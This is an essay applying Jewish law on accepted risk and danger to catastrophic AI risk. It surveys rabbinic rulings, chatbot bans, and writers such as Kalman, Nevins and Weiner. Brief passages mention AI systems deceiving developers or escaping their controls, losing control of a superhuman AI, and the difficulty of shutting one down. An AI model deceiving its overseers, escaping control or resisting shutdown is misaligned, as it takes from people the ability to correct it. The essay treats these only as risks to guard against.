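Medieval commentators on the case of the three women disagreed about whether people must rely on the verse or may still take precautions. Rashi wrote that Rabbi Meir *permits* the women to use the cloth, which would otherwise break a prohibition on wasting seed. The Ritva, Yom Tov of Seville, took Rashi to mean that the other sages forbid it. He found this absurd, because it would force a woman into danger because of a verse about God's protection. He preferred the Tosafot's view that Rabbi Meir *requires* the precaution and the other sages leave the choice to her.

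Yeshivat Har Etzion traces the disagreement to two readings of the verse. Rashi could forbid the precaution only if the verse means that the law recognises no danger here, because a recognised danger would override the prohibition. A later responsum, the *Torat Chesed*, supports this reading on the grounds that nobody has heard of such injuries and people need not worry about uncommon harm. On the Ritva's reading, the danger remains, but the verse permits a person to take the risk.

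The Rosh, Asher ben Yechiel, seems to support the no-danger reading. When considering whether to relax the rules about wine that non-Jews had touched, he compared them with the ban on uncovered drinks, which did not apply where there were no snakes. He added that people neglect precautions in many matters because God guards the simple. Since he cites the verse alongside the example of places without snakes, he appears to treat both as cases where the danger is absent. But he makes the remark in passing and does not explain it.

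The Talmud's wording favours the Ritva, because a woman in no danger would not need mercy from heaven. Lauterbach, in the collection *The fetus and fertility*, thinks the other sages did not consider the minor's death in childbirth so likely. If he is right, they disagreed with Rabbi Meir about medicine as well as law.

The two readings lead to different rulings on circumcision. The Ritva wrote that a father who does not want to circumcise his son on a cloudy day may wait, and does well to. If the cloudy day is a Sabbath, he thought it fitting to postpone. Amital infers that on Rashi's view the father would have to go ahead, because without danger he has no excuse for delay. Under the no-danger reading, a person can therefore lose the right to be cautious, at least when caution means neglecting a duty.

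David ibn Zimra, known as the Radbaz, took a position between them. He wrote that even if the verse means there is no danger, this is because God makes a dangerous situation safe. Anyone may worry that they do not deserve this mercy, so each of the three women may use the cloth if she wishes. The *Achiezer*, a later collection of responsa, argued that Rashi held the same view, citing his comment on Niddah 45a, where he calls the cloth these women's remedy. The *Binyan Tziyon* had read Rashi as forbidding it. Rashi may therefore not have held the strict view that most discussions attribute to him.

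A related question is how the law treats someone who fears a danger that everyone else dismisses. Joseph Rosen, the Rogatchover, noticed that the Mishnah exempts a person who puts out a lamp on the Sabbath "because he is afraid" of robbers or an evil spirit. He concluded that frightened people may break the Sabbath to protect themselves even if the danger is not real. According to Amital, other people may not break it for them.

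### How far the permission reaches

The Tosafot Rid limits how often the harm may occur but leaves open how severe it may be. The Ra'ah, another medieval commentator, cites a version of the passage in which a minor who conceived would certainly die, and he reasons that heaven's mercy must therefore lie in her not conceiving. If he is right, the principle can cover a small chance of an event that would certainly be fatal. This supports applying the principle to AI, because even a severe catastrophe could fall under it if the chance were small enough.

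*Halachic Attitudes* finds a further limit in Rashi's account of Rabbi Meir: nobody should rely on the verse when a safe and lawful alternative exists. In the fifteenth century, the *Terumat ha-Deshen* doubted whether a scholar who knows about a danger counts as simple.

Some authorities distinguish natural dangers from occult ones. *Practical Focused Talmudic Astrology* observes that rabbis once took the planets and demons quite seriously, and the Talmud has many warnings about occult dangers. In Pesachim 110b, for example, eating or drinking things in pairs mainly harms people who worry about it. *The rule of Dashu Bah Rabim and Shomer Pesaim Hashem*, a guide that follows Chabad practice, reports that, according to a letter in the *Igros Kodesh*, an occult danger disappears completely when the public ignores it, while a natural danger lessens but may partly remain.

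This distinction makes sense even to someone who does not believe in demons, because a danger that depends on fear should weaken when people stop being afraid. Venom harms people whether or not they fear it, and so would a pathogen that someone designed with AI. If public indifference to AI has any legal weight, it is only as evidence about how dangerous AI already is.

Authorities also disagree about whether the principle can extend to new dangers. According to the guide, some restrict it to dangers that earlier authorities expressly exempted, which would exclude AI. Others require that the risky act fulfil a commandment, a condition that Ovadia Yosef rejected. That condition is hard to reconcile with the figs, since eating fruit at night fulfils no commandment. Still others apply the verse to any danger the public ignores, and the guide follows them in practice. Its example is flying, so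 on this view the verse can cover a technology unknown to the sages.

### The argument for applying it to AI

The argument for extending the principle to advanced AI has to be built from these cases. Someone who insisted on proof that no snake had touched his fig would never eat one after dark, just as someone who insisted on proof that an aircraft was safe would never fly. People now use AI for translation, programming and school essays without demanding such proof. If a small chance that these systems will contribute to a disaster were enough to forbid them, it is hard to see which important technology would be permitted.

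Suppose that one in a series of ever more capable AI systems would be disastrous, and nobody can say which. To be sure of avoiding it, developers would have to stop well before they reached it and stay stopped. Similarly, a couple who wanted to be sure of avoiding the ninetieth day would have to abstain for a good while before and after it. Abaye knew that earlier sages had compared sex on that day to bloodshed, and he still told couples to carry on. He seems to have thought that couples should not let a warning govern their whole marriage when nobody can tie it to a particular moment.

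Jewish law also gives reasons not to turn every fear into a prohibition. Rabbi Meir could describe exactly how each of the three women might come to harm, but the majority still refused to make the precaution compulsory. Likewise, a detailed account of how AI could kill everyone does not by itself justify a ban. On the view usually attributed to Rashi, the majority went further and forbade a precaution that conflicted with another duty. Someone who thinks developing AI medicine is a duty could argue that unfounded fear gives nobody the right to delay it. The Rogatchover's rule would let worried people avoid AI without requiring everyone else to avoid it.

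Finally, societies learn by use. On the same page as the cloudy-day ruling, Rabbi Yehuda warns that it is dangerous to circumcise a man a second time after his foreskin has been drawn forward. His colleagues reply that many men had the operation in the time of Bar Kokhba, who led a Jewish revolt against Rome in the second century, and later fathered children. AI developers can make a similar argument from experience, because the public finds faults that laboratories miss. The history of pouring away uncovered wine also shows that people can keep a precaution for a long time without testing the belief behind it.

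This argument works well for ordinary AI failures, such as a wrong answer or a badly written program. These failures happen often, do limited damage, and give developers a chance to fix what went wrong.

### What habit can show about a danger that comes only once

On the no-danger reading, public habit matters because it is evidence that an activity is safe. How much it shows depends on the kind of danger. If fathers circumcised 3,000 babies on cloudy days and none died, one could be about 95 per cent confident that the risk was below one in a thousand, because

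0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

The calculation assumes that the cases are alike, that deaths would be noticed, and that someone would be left to count them. The last assumption held for Rabbi Yehuda's colleagues, who could count the children of Bar Kokhba's men, but it would fail after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

The story of the barrel shows the difference. A young snake's venom sinks, but Rashi explains that an old snake's floats and a middle-aged snake's stays in the middle, so no place in the queue is safe. People learned of the danger because someone died and others survived to tell the story. If the tenth cup had killed everyone, nobody could have told it. For the same reason, anyone who looks back on the history of AI will find that it has not yet caused human extinction, however great the risk was.

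Survival still counts for something. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that new generations of AI carry no risk of extinction or that each carries a 10 per cent risk. If the risk is real, the chance of surviving five generations is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. After five safe generations, the probability that the risk is real falls from 50 per cent to

0.59 / (1 + 0.59) ≈ 37 per cent.

This figure would fall below 1 per cent only after 44 safe generations. But if the risk were real, humanity would have less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving that many. The numbers in this example are invented, and it assumes that the risk does not grow as the systems become more capable, which favours the case for permission.

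A defender of the principle can reply that a catastrophe might not come without warning. If it had the same causes as smaller failures, years of widespread use without serious accidents would be evidence against a catastrophe. This argument is reasonable, and it could give the public's habit of using AI considerable weight. But researchers would have to determine whether the large danger shares its causes with the small ones, since that can't be inferred from the habit itself.

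Medieval rabbis had a dispute of this kind about bloodletting on the eve of Shavuot, the festival that marks the giving of the Torah. The Talmud forbids it because a spirit named Tavo'ach, "slaughter", was present on that date and would have killed all the Israelites if they had refused the Torah. According to *Halachic Attitudes*, a later commentary explains that such influences return on the same date every year. Rabbenu Peretz noted that many people had become used to letting blood on this date, and argued that God guards the simple then as he does on Fridays. Meir of Rothenburg disagreed and forbade bloodletting on the eve of every festival.

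*Halachic Attitudes* suggests that the two men disagreed about what a record without harm proves. The harmless Fridays showed that Mars had no bad influence on that day. Tavo'ach was dangerous by nature, so the years without harm showed only that God had protected people so far, and did not guarantee that he would continue to. The Rema ruled in line with Meir. Later authorities made an exception for dangerously ill patients, partly because bloodletting had become safer since Talmudic times.

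This explanation is the modern article's own. Even so, the dispute shows that public habit did not always settle the matter, even for authorities who accepted the verse. Anyone who believes that advanced AI is dangerous by nature can accept its safety record in full and still argue, with Meir of Rothenburg, that the record proves little. The dispute is not a precedent about extinction, though, because bloodletting endangered one patient at a time.

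### If the danger remains

The Ritva's reading avoids this problem because it does not treat habit as proof of safety. It permits a person to enter a small but real danger. If it is correct, advocates of AI could accept that a catastrophe is possible and still claim permission to proceed. But they would have to show that a catastrophe is unlikely, and people's willingness to use AI cannot show that.

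The Ritva permits people to accept the danger but also lets them refuse it. The woman may use the cloth, and the father may wait for a clear day, which the Ritva thinks is the better choice. Someone who prefers not to risk human extinction has no comparable option if others take that risk.

The Radbaz also allows for refusal, although he starts from God's protection. A believer could extend his worry from the individual to humanity and wonder whether the world as a whole deserves mercy. A secular regulator cannot ask that question, but can ask whether a reassurance that holds for most people may fail in a particular case. The three women could at least compare their pregnancies with others, whereas an AI catastrophe has no earlier cases for comparison.

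Abaye allowed couples to carry on as usual because they could not know which day was the ninetieth. AI developers can learn a good deal about a system before they release it, by testing what it can do and whether its safeguards hold, so a company that skips these tests cannot claim the same leniency. Daf Digest quotes a teaching that God protects a fool only when he knows that he is a fool. This is a moral lesson, not a rule of law, but it fits a company that trusts its own judgment without checking it.

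Test results can also change which rule applies. The Tosafot permitted the ordinary fig because nothing about it looked wrong, and forbade the pecked one because it was visibly damaged. If a test shows a system deceiving its developers or escaping their controls, that is a warning sign, and the system is closer to the pecked fig.

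## What rabbis have said about the dangers of AI

Since 2023 a number of rabbis have called AI dangerous, and some have forbidden their followers to use it. Most mean a danger to faith, character or Jewish learning. Fewer have written about machines that kill people or escape human control, and they have drawn on the laws of agency, the legend of the golem and the history of organ transplants. None seems to have applied either the stringency rule or the accepted-risk principle to a catastrophe caused by AI. Rabbis do much of their teaching aloud, so such a ruling could exist in a lecture, but the writers who follow the subject do not mention one.

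### The bans on chatbots

In late April 2023, more than a dozen rabbis of Skver, a Hasidic sect based in a village northwest of New York City, published a letter against ChatGPT and similar programs. Israel365 News' *Hasidic rabbis rule* (2023) quotes the letter's warning of a "terrible danger" that not everyone has recognised. The rabbis compared the software to the unfiltered internet, open to heresy of every kind. They cited Numbers 15:39, which tells the Israelites not to stray after their hearts and eyes, and prohibited all use of AI, even by telephone.

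About two months later, 25 rabbis, including prominent heads of yeshivas (Talmudic colleges), went further and forbade chatbots without exception, even when a person needs one for business. In their text, which appears in Israel365 News' *25 major rabbis rule it's forbidden to use AI* (2023), they predict that anyone who starts using a chatbot will slide from smaller sins to greater ones. They concede that nobody can yet see how great the danger is, but say it will become clear.

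The Gur dynasty, another large Hasidic group, had issued a decree by June 2026. According to Israel National News, Gur rabbis in Israel, London and the United States called AI "the evil inclination of our generation" and more dangerous than the open internet. Their main concern is that people are becoming addicted to talking with something that is not alive, so they forbid any dialogue with AI, including for work and with automated customer service. They allow some tools that only produce an output, such as an image, if the community's supervisors approve. The decree is therefore narrower than the two bans of 2023.

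None of the three cites *chamira sakanta me'issura* in the press quotations, and the rule would not fit their argument well. A chatbot that leads someone into heresy exposes him to sin, which would count under the rule as a prohibition rather than a danger. The bans are closer to the plain meaning of the verses in Deuteronomy 4, which concern the soul.

Because the danger is spiritual, the rabbis can be stricter than Jewish law is about physical danger. Yechezkel Landa let a poor man hunt among wild animals to earn a living, but neither the 25 rabbis nor the Gur decree makes an exception for livelihood. They also focus on harm to the user. A Gur Hasid who never speaks to a chatbot would be as exposed as anyone else to a pathogen that someone designed with AI. The exception for image tools would be odd if the concern were mass death rather than conversation.

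The bans have a precedent. Sapir's *Jewish Technophobia an Old Story* reports that 29 Haredi (strictly Orthodox) rabbis banned the internet in January 2000, calling it the greatest menace Jewish culture had ever faced. Such a warning shows how seriously a community takes a threat to its way of life, but it is poor evidence about whether AI could kill people, which these rabbis were not trying to assess.

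### Why catastrophe has had little attention

Rabbis have often asked narrow questions about new technology. According to Sapir's *Judaism at the Speed of Technical Change* (2023), one of the first rabbis to notice the Zeppelin asked only whether a *sukkah*, the hut in which Jews eat during an autumn festival, may stand under one. When radio arrived, rabbis discussed whether a cantor could lead prayers over the air. They largely ignored firearms, which did not particularly affect relations within the Jewish community.

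The essay by rishonimpodcast, written about two years after ChatGPT's release, describes the same habit in the discussion of AI. Its unnamed author lists four questions, from least to most important: whether AI can help people study Torah, whether it has a soul, whether it will take away jobs, and whether it could go rogue or otherwise cause a mass catastrophe. The author says rabbis have written less about the more important questions. Countless articles address the first, while the last has had "virtually no serious treatment".

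The author sympathizes with the rabbis' reasons. A rabbi asked whether some chicken soup is kosher does not first ask whether the kitchen is on fire, because it very probably isn't, and most rabbis have not seen AI as that sort of emergency. They also have plenty of texts about who may teach Torah, and none about a society that collapses because of its technology. Courts could extend the laws about goring bulls to cars, but the author doubts that the sources offer an equally obvious starting point for catastrophic AI. If they offer no guidance, the author adds, Jews still have to think the problem through.

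The essay also raises the question of whether a conscientious Jew must avoid contributing what would probably be "minuscule amounts of uncertain risk", for example by using AI tools or helping to build them. It leaves the answer for a sequel. Someone might dismiss the worry because the risk is uncertain or because one person's share of it is tiny. The sages did not accept uncertainty as an excuse in the case of uncovered water. The size of the share is harder to judge, because the owner of a roof without a railing creates the whole hazard himself, whereas thousands of engineers and hundreds of millions of users each add a little to the risk from AI.

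A tiny share of an enormous harm can still be serious. Suppose AI had a 1 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people, which is an expected loss of 80 million lives. Someone responsible for one ten-millionth of that risk would account for

80,000,000 × 0.0000001 = 8

expected deaths. These numbers are invented, and they assume that the risk would fall if one person withdrew, which may be untrue if a colleague would do the same work. They do show that "minuscule" cannot settle the question by itself. An engineer at a leading company and a student who asks a chatbot for a translation could also have very different shares.

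Other observers blame a lack of expertise and of conversation. In *Jews Aren't Loud Enough about AI*, Kalman (2024) complained that Jewish writers kept publishing first reactions without engaging with, or apparently even reading, one another's work. In Jewish Insider's *As AI reshapes society, Jewish leaders grapple with what comes next* (June 2026), Sara Wolkenfeld of the online library Sefaria says it is unclear whose job it is to think about AI. Zvika Krieger, a rabbi in Berkeley who advises Anthropic and OpenAI, says that most Jewish leaders know little about the technology and that he is often the only person in the room who has worked for a tech company.

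### Loss of control as a religious question

David Zvi Kalman, a scholar at the Shalom Hartman Institute, a Jewish research and education centre, has come closer than most to the problem that worries AI researchers. Kalman (2024) compares AI developers with God in *On AI, Jewish Thought Has Something Distinct to Say*, an essay for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology. God made human beings in his image and gave them a law that they have struggled to follow ever since. Developers now make something in the human image and worry that its code will not keep it in line. They call this the alignment problem, and Kalman writes that for Jews it is "all of history".

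He concludes that developers should feel "real trepidation" and should build and maintain their systems extremely carefully. He does not say how likely a catastrophe is or when a developer would have to stop. His comparison may understate the difficulty, because when humanity goes wrong in Genesis, God sends a flood and starts again with Noah's family, while people who lost control of an AI more powerful than themselves would have no such remedy.

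Jonathan Sacks, the former British chief rabbi, who died in 2020, named super-intelligent computers and radical Islamists as the two dangers of the twenty-first century. The passages that Israel365 News quotes are mainly about power and idolatry. Sacks wrote that new technology at first benefits a few people at the expense of many, and that people are on the road to ruin once they value things above other people. Mordechai Lightstone, a Chabad rabbi who works with Jews in the technology industry, has a related fear. He told J. Weekly that even artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, would never truly be alive in the Torah's terms, and that it would be dangerous to confuse "the work of human hands" with a living thing. That mistake would not necessarily kill anyone. It might make people slower to switch off a dangerous system, though Lightstone does not draw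 this conclusion.

Goldschmidt, the president of the Conference of European Rabbis, is more reassuring. In *The creeping dangers of AI*, he worries that people will stop choosing and thinking for themselves. Jewish philosophers identified those abilities with the divine image in humans, so he regards their loss as a religious harm. He wants people to keep deciding questions of Jewish law, but he welcomes AI in medicine and industry. He writes that humankind "does not need to be afraid" and recalls the Hasidic masters' advice to trust that the world is developing for the good.

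This trust sounds a little like "God guards the simple", but Goldschmidt does not cite the verse or discuss extinction. He is writing about work and independent thought, where people can notice a loss and change their habits. It would be unfair to read his encouragement as a ruling that nobody needs to take precautions against a catastrophe.

In April 2026 Joseph Potasnik, the executive vice president of the New York Board of Rabbis, raised some of these concerns at the first gathering of the Faith-AI Covenant, with representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI in the audience. He quoted Moses' command to "choose life" and added that choosing life can bring its own dangers. He said that God forbade Adam and Eve to eat from the tree of knowledge, and that knowledge "without guardrails" can be very dangerous. He did not say what the guardrails should be. Anthropic also held a private two-day meeting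 that spring for several religious minorities, including Jews. Kalman, who attended an April meeting under a promise of privacy, arrived sceptical and left hopeful. Jewish Insider reports no ruling or joint statement on catastrophic risk from either event.

### Phobia, doubt and the example of Asilomar

Michael Abraham, the Israeli rabbi who holds that a ban based on danger lapses once someone is convinced there is no danger, thinks much of the fear of AI is psychological. His column *And you shall be like God, knowing good and evil*, from about 2018, compares it to a child's fear of a dragon in the closet. His main example is the self-driving car. When one killed a pedestrian, people around the world demanded that machines not make such decisions, yet human drivers kill hundreds of people a year in Israel alone without a similar outcry. He infers that people care more about who makes the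 decision than about how many die. He also denies that Jewish law has any general ban on "playing God".

In 2023, Abraham's *On Technological Phobias and AI Rulings* extended the argument to software that answers questions of Jewish law. Another rabbi had cited Menashe Klein's opinion that it is better for a person to check a Torah scroll and make a mistake than for a computer to check it correctly. Abraham finds this absurd. He sees no reason in principle not to rely on a machine's rulings if they are good, and he proposes testing the machine with the exams rabbis take for ordination.

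Abraham's diagnosis may well be right about many people, but a fear can have a psychological cause and still be justified. His comparison of self-driving cars with human drivers works because both have accidents often enough to count, and it also depends on being able to correct mistakes. Abraham points out that engineers who find an error in a self-driving car can retrain the software almost at once, whereas human drivers go on making the same errors. That is an advantage on the road, but engineers could not retrain a system that had killed them. He accepts that there is room for regulation to protect human survival as well as morality, so his objection to apocalyptic talk is not an argument against precautions.

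Mitchell Marcus, the AI researcher who attended the talk at MIT about the Asilomar conference, raises more technical doubts in an essay from about 2023. He strongly doubts that AI threatens human existence, and he thought ChatGPT much less capable than its developers claimed. Predictions of machines that outthink all humanity relied on computers doubling in speed every two years, but individual computers stopped getting faster around 2005. The human brain is highly organised at birth, so he doubts that a computer could organise itself simply by taking in information. He also noticed that companies began to warn of extinction just as the press was reporting their models' weaknesses.

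These arguments are weaker now than when he made them. Even if the speed of a single computer grows more slowly, developers can still link many thousands together or find better ways to train a model. His suspicion about the companies' motives is reasonable, but a company can have a commercial reason to issue a true warning, so the quality of the technical evidence must be judged separately.

Despite his doubts about extinction, he worries about biased decisions on loans and bail, sudden mass unemployment and autonomous weapons. He wants new systems to undergo a rigorous, compulsory evaluation by technologists and well-informed outsiders. As a student, he saw that about a third of the audience for the Asilomar talk came from the AI laboratory. He writes that they had evidently realised they might one day have to slow or stop their own research.

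Marcus considers a similar temporary ban on AI but settles on compulsory evaluation. He does not trust the industry to regulate itself. The gene-splicing biologists stopped before their field had a commercial market, while AI companies already have products to sell and a conflict of interest. Asilomar shows that scientists can pause before an accident, but it is little reason to leave the decision to developers who stand to profit. The biologists also had a clear condition for resuming work, and a pause in AI would need one that is equally easy to check.

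### Who answers for a machine that kills

Marcus relies on a rabbinic ruling when discussing autonomous weapons. The Conservative movement, a denomination that treats Jewish law as binding but open to development, has a committee that votes on such rulings, called responsa. In June 2019 the committee voted 18 to 0 to approve *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (Nevins, 2019), in which Daniel Nevins asks who is responsible for what a machine does and whether it may make decisions about life and death.

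He begins with the law of agency. Ordinarily an agent's act counts as the sender's own, but if someone sends an agent to steal, the agent is liable, because he should have obeyed God instead of the sender. The Talmud (Bava Metzia 10b) considers whether this exception also applies to a courtyard, which can acquire goods for its owner when they land in it. Ravina says the sender escapes liability only if the agent is bound by the law. Rav Sama says the agent must have been free to refuse. A courtyard meets neither condition, so its owner is liable.

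Nevins treats present-day AI like the courtyard. He considers it as absurd to whip a self-driving car for murdering a pedestrian as to punish a courtyard for stealing a goat. Responsibility must stay with people, although he does not settle how the designer, manufacturer, seller and user should divide it. They therefore cannot excuse themselves by saying that the machine decided for itself. This rule offers limited protection against extinction, because no court would be left to hold anyone liable.

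His ruling on weapons is meant to prevent the harm. A human must authorise any lethal attack on people, because otherwise commanders could use such weapons without answering for the results. He adds that Jewish law requires very strong evidence before anyone may be killed, and that even a person defending himself may not kill if less force would do. He takes seriously the argument that machines, which don't panic or get angry, might obey the laws of war better than soldiers. But machines can also misread a situation. He recalls a Soviet officer who, in September 1983, doubted a computer's report of incoming American missiles and checked it before passing on the alarm, and asks whether an automated system would have waited.

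Abraham, by contrast, thinks a global ban on autonomous weapons is naive because dictators and terrorists would ignore it. Nevins acknowledges that a country that keeps people in control may be at a military disadvantage, but he still wants the laws of war to require human control.

The responsum comes closest to discussing catastrophe in a passage about the golem, an artificial man whom a mystic brings to life with a divine name. In the early eighteenth century Tzvi Ashkenazi asked whether a golem could count towards the ten people needed for public prayer. He ruled that it could not, and that destroying one was not murder, because it had not been born of a human being. His son Jacob Emden agreed and added a family story. Their ancestor Eliyahu of Chelm saw his golem growing and feared that it would "destroy the world". The golem scratched his face as he tore the divine name from its forehead,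 and it turned to dust.

In a footnote, Nevins connects this with a Talmudic teaching that the newly created world kept expanding until God told it "enough". He suggests that restraining AI may prove harder than creating it. The golem story fits the case for precaution because Eliyahu acted on a fear, before the golem had done any harm. The injury could also be a warning against waiting until a creation is hard to stop. But Emden tells the story as an aside and does not use it to decide any point of law. Nevins's three formal rulings concern work on the Sabbath, human control over lethal decisions and the use of robots in ritual. He mentions neither the stringency rule nor the accepted-risk principle in them.

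Ashkenazi's decision about murder may have more legal value than the legend. If an AI system has the status of a golem, its makers may destroy it when they think it dangerous. But Kalman wants Jews to consider giving some degree of personhood to machines that present themselves as people. He intends this partly to give developers a reason to take more care, but it could also make shutting a system down on suspicion alone harder to justify.

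### "Yes, but not yet"

Jason Weiner, the senior rabbi of the Cedars-Sinai hospital system in Los Angeles, makes the fullest rabbinic case for caution about new technology. His *Using Precedents of Jewish Law to Approach CRISPR and AI* discusses AI alongside the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Most of what he says about AI concerns medicine. He fears that hospitals will become less personal, and that software will recommend treatments based on values that an observant patient does not share. He then turns to the precautionary principle and cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who considers AI that does not share human goals the greatest threat to humanity's future in the next hundred years.

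Weiner describes the strong form of the principle but treats it as temporary. His answer to a promising and dangerous invention is "Yes, but not yet". Society may need to slow down so that its wisdom can catch up with its abilities. He thinks many rabbis have already followed this approach in medicine.

In the 1960s, rabbis discouraged healthy people from donating a kidney because of the danger. By 1981 a leading responsum called donation a *mitzvah*, a religious good deed, and later authorities encouraged it strongly. Rabbis forbade patients to receive artificial hearts when these were experimental, but said that the ruling would change if the devices became safe and routine. Moshe Shternbuch, an Israeli authority, wrote in 1991 that in vitro fertilisation was totally prohibited. He softened his position in stages, and in 2014 he ruled that the treatment was obligatory because it had proved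 safe and effective for having children. Rabbi Mendel Shafran explained that an authority should watch how a new technology works before permitting it.

The IVF case supports the argument less well than the kidney and artificial heart cases, where the rabbis gave danger as their reason. Weiner himself records that Shternbuch first objected to IVF because it wasted seed and threatened the purity of family lineage, and better medical results do not directly answer either objection.

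Asher Weiss, a prominent authority in Jerusalem, told Weiner in 2023 that many of the earlier rabbis had been too cautious. He said that when the purpose is to save lives, new technology should advance as fast as proper precautions allow. He compared it to an ambulance, which should hurry to the patient but must not be driven so recklessly that it never arrives. Weiss would keep many of the precautions that Weiner recommends, so the two men differ more about speed than about safeguards.

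Weiner does not cite *chamira sakanta me'issura* or "God guards the simple", though his precedents touch on both. The rabbis initially treated an uncertain danger strictly, as the first principle would suggest, and relaxed when experience showed that the risk was low, which fits one reading of the second. They could wait for that experience because patients and doctors outside their communities tried the new operations first. Some of those people were harmed, and the rabbis could study the results. If an AI might kill everyone, no community could safely wait while others tried it.

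## How likely, how near and how well evidenced a danger must be

Rabbis could revise their view of kidney donation because surgeons kept operating and other people could count the deaths. Where no such count is possible, someone still has to decide how likely a harm must be before the law treats it as a danger. Jewish law has no agreed figure. Some authorities take any doubt seriously, some mention one chance in a thousand, and others look at what people fear or how often harm occurs. Other rulings depend on whether the danger is already present, and for AI that matters more than how likely the danger is.

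### Any doubt at all

The strictest test comes from the laws of rescue on the Sabbath, under which people dig through rubble without knowing whether anyone is there and may try a remedy that might fail. The *Magen Avraham*, a seventeenth-century commentary on Karo's code, allowed people to break the Sabbath only for a medicine known to work. But Joseph Teomim replied that an experimental drug might also save a life, as Avihud Schwartz explains in *Pikuach Nefesh and Doubtful Pikuach Nefesh* (2022), a Hebrew lesson from Yeshivat Har Etzion.

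The code does set a limit, which oddly depends on whether the rest of a group stays in place. In Yoma 84b, on Sefaria, the rabbis discuss which case Samuel meant when he said that the sages did not follow the majority. Their examples assume that people break the Sabbath only to save a Jew, though Schwartz writes that authorities have agreed for centuries that people must break it to save anyone. In Karo's example, nine non-Jews and one Jew are in a courtyard. One of the ten walks into another courtyard, where a building collapses on him. Rescuers dig, because the rest of the group has stayed in place and the law treats a doubt about a fixed group as evenly balanced. But if all ten leave and a building collapses on one who turns off on the way, rescuers assume that he belongs to the majority and do not dig.

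The chance that the buried man is the Jew is one in ten in both cases, so the rule cannot be that every chance above zero counts. A legal convention decides whether a doubt about a life is large enough to require a rescue, which is hard to reconcile with Graff's argument that such conventions have no place where people face danger. Nobody would now leave the man under the rubble, but the example shows that even the strictest test had a limit, and that the limit was not set as a percentage.

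### One in a thousand

The nearest thing to a percentage is in responsum 60 of Akiva Eiger, the rabbi of Posen in the early nineteenth century. The Jewish Link's *Halachic Principles of Pikuach Nefesh* reports that he mentions "in passing" that a one-in-a-thousand chance of death is not a danger in law. The remark was incidental to the question he was answering, which, according to Schwartz, was whether a device that a doctor had fitted at the entrance to a woman's womb would come between her body and the water when she immersed in a ritual bath. He wondered whether the device had to be protecting her life to be exempt, or whether it was enough that removing it would cause her great pain.

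Other authorities also used the phrase "one in a thousand" and reached opposite results. The *Magen Avraham* forbade killing the *semamit*, a small household creature, on the Sabbath, partly because only one in a thousand is dangerous. People had killed it because they thought it would poison their food if it fell into the pot. The *Maggid Mishneh* put the risk of death in childbirth below one in a thousand but still let helpers break the Sabbath. An editor's note to Schwartz's lesson plays down the conflict. The *Magen Avraham* had two other reasons, that the creature rarely falls into food and that the cook can cover the pot, and the editor thinks neither writer meant the number literally.

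The *Tiferet Yisrael*, a nineteenth-century commentary on the Mishnah, also gives a figure of one in a thousand, for the risk of death from an inoculation, apparently against smallpox. Bleich (2003) explains in *Survey of Recent Halakhic Periodical Literature* that the inoculation exposes a healthy patient to this risk. The commentary permits it because the disease is more likely to kill him. If the law ignored one-in-a-thousand risks, the comparison with the disease would have been unnecessary.

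"One in a thousand" therefore seems to have meant something like "hardly ever". Eiger did not set a cutoff that would permit an AI company to take a calculated risk of one in 1,100 but forbid a risk of one in 900.

### What people run from

Shlomo Zalman Auerbach's test is whether most people would flee from the danger, and it sets no numerical threshold. Exploring Judaism gives a practical version, which is whether someone would rush to deal with the problem on a weekday or leave it until later. Abraham, in *Regarding the commandment to safeguard one's life*, agrees that nobody can set a precise threshold, and says that rabbis commonly go by how a reasonable person, religious or not, would act. When a reader asked him for a percentage, Abraham distinguished the danger itself, which varies continuously, from the ruling about it.

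Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Conduct on Weekdays as a Standard for Pikuach Nefesh* collects Auerbach's examples. During a cholera epidemic, leading rabbis let healthy people eat on Yom Kippur. Auerbach thought the public's fear of catching the disease justified this, even though these people were in no immediate danger. He would not let a medical school open on the Sabbath, although its graduates will save lives, because the students take holidays and nobody treats lectures as urgent.

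Eliezer Waldenberg, who taught Jewish law to the doctors of a Jerusalem hospital, thought this would lead to chaos. He knew of a famous authority who was frightened by every small symptom and sent for a professor, and he asked whether that man could break the Sabbath each time. He also asked whether a group that foolishly saw no need to hurry to people in danger on weekdays would have to leave them to die on the Sabbath.

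Yitzchak Koffman, who wrote a handbook of Jewish law for soldiers, kept Auerbach's test but applied it to the person in charge. Suppose a light shows that something, usually a wild animal, has touched a border fence. If the local commander would send soldiers at once on a weekday, they may go on the Sabbath, but if he would let them sleep or finish watching a show, they may not. If he wants them to go and they dawdle out of laziness, the commander's view still decides. This answers Waldenberg's point about the nervous man better than his point about the foolish group, because a commander can be foolish too.

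Another test is whether harm is common. The Talmud (Berakhot 33a) rules that a person at prayer should not stop for a snake coiled round his foot, but should stop for a scorpion. According to Yeshivat Har Etzion, the *Kovetz Shiurim* reasons that most snakes do not kill, so harm from them is uncommon and someone busy with a commandment may rely on the commandment's protection. By this reasoning, a person would continue praying despite a risk well above one in a thousand, but the rule covers only people who are carrying out a commandment. Auerbach gave a similar explanation, and added that the man can see the snake is calm and so is certain it will not hurt him.

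### No patient in sight

All these tests assume an identifiable threat, such as a collapsed building or a snake. In the eighteenth century, Yechezkel Landa received a question about a case without one. A man in London had died during an operation, and his doctors wanted to open the body so they could treat the next such patient better. One rabbi permitted it as a way to save lives. Another objected because Jewish law forbids mutilating the dead.

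Landa forbade it. He wrote that if this were even a doubtful case of saving life, it would obviously be permitted and the rabbis would have had nothing to argue about. But there was no patient "before us", only the possibility that one would turn up. If that possibility were enough, people could grind herbs and prepare lancets every Sabbath in case someone fell ill that night. He added that it would be hard to draw a line between the near and distant future. The Chatam Sofer followed him when a man asked to leave his body to science. According to Yeshivat Har Etzion, though, the Chatam Sofer wrote in another responsum that the sages had set aside Torah prohibitions to prevent a future danger, so he thought future dangers could sometimes count.

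Avraham Karelitz (d. 1953), a leading authority in Israel known as the Chazon Ish, restated the rule. He held that it depends on whether the danger is common, not on whether a patient is present, and he excluded future dangers that have no trace in the present. If such dangers counted, he argued, people could make weapons on the Sabbath in peacetime, and no commandment would survive. He also reasoned that we are not experts in the future, and that what we took for a rescue sometimes turns into a disaster.

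Waldenberg combined these rulings into a formula. A small chance overrides the commandments only if the source of the danger and the person at risk are both before us. If either is missing, the ordinary rule returns and people go by what usually happens. A doctor may therefore answer his telephone on the Sabbath only if he knows that most of the calls he gets then are about lives in danger. (In Waldenberg's day, making the connection broke a Torah prohibition.)

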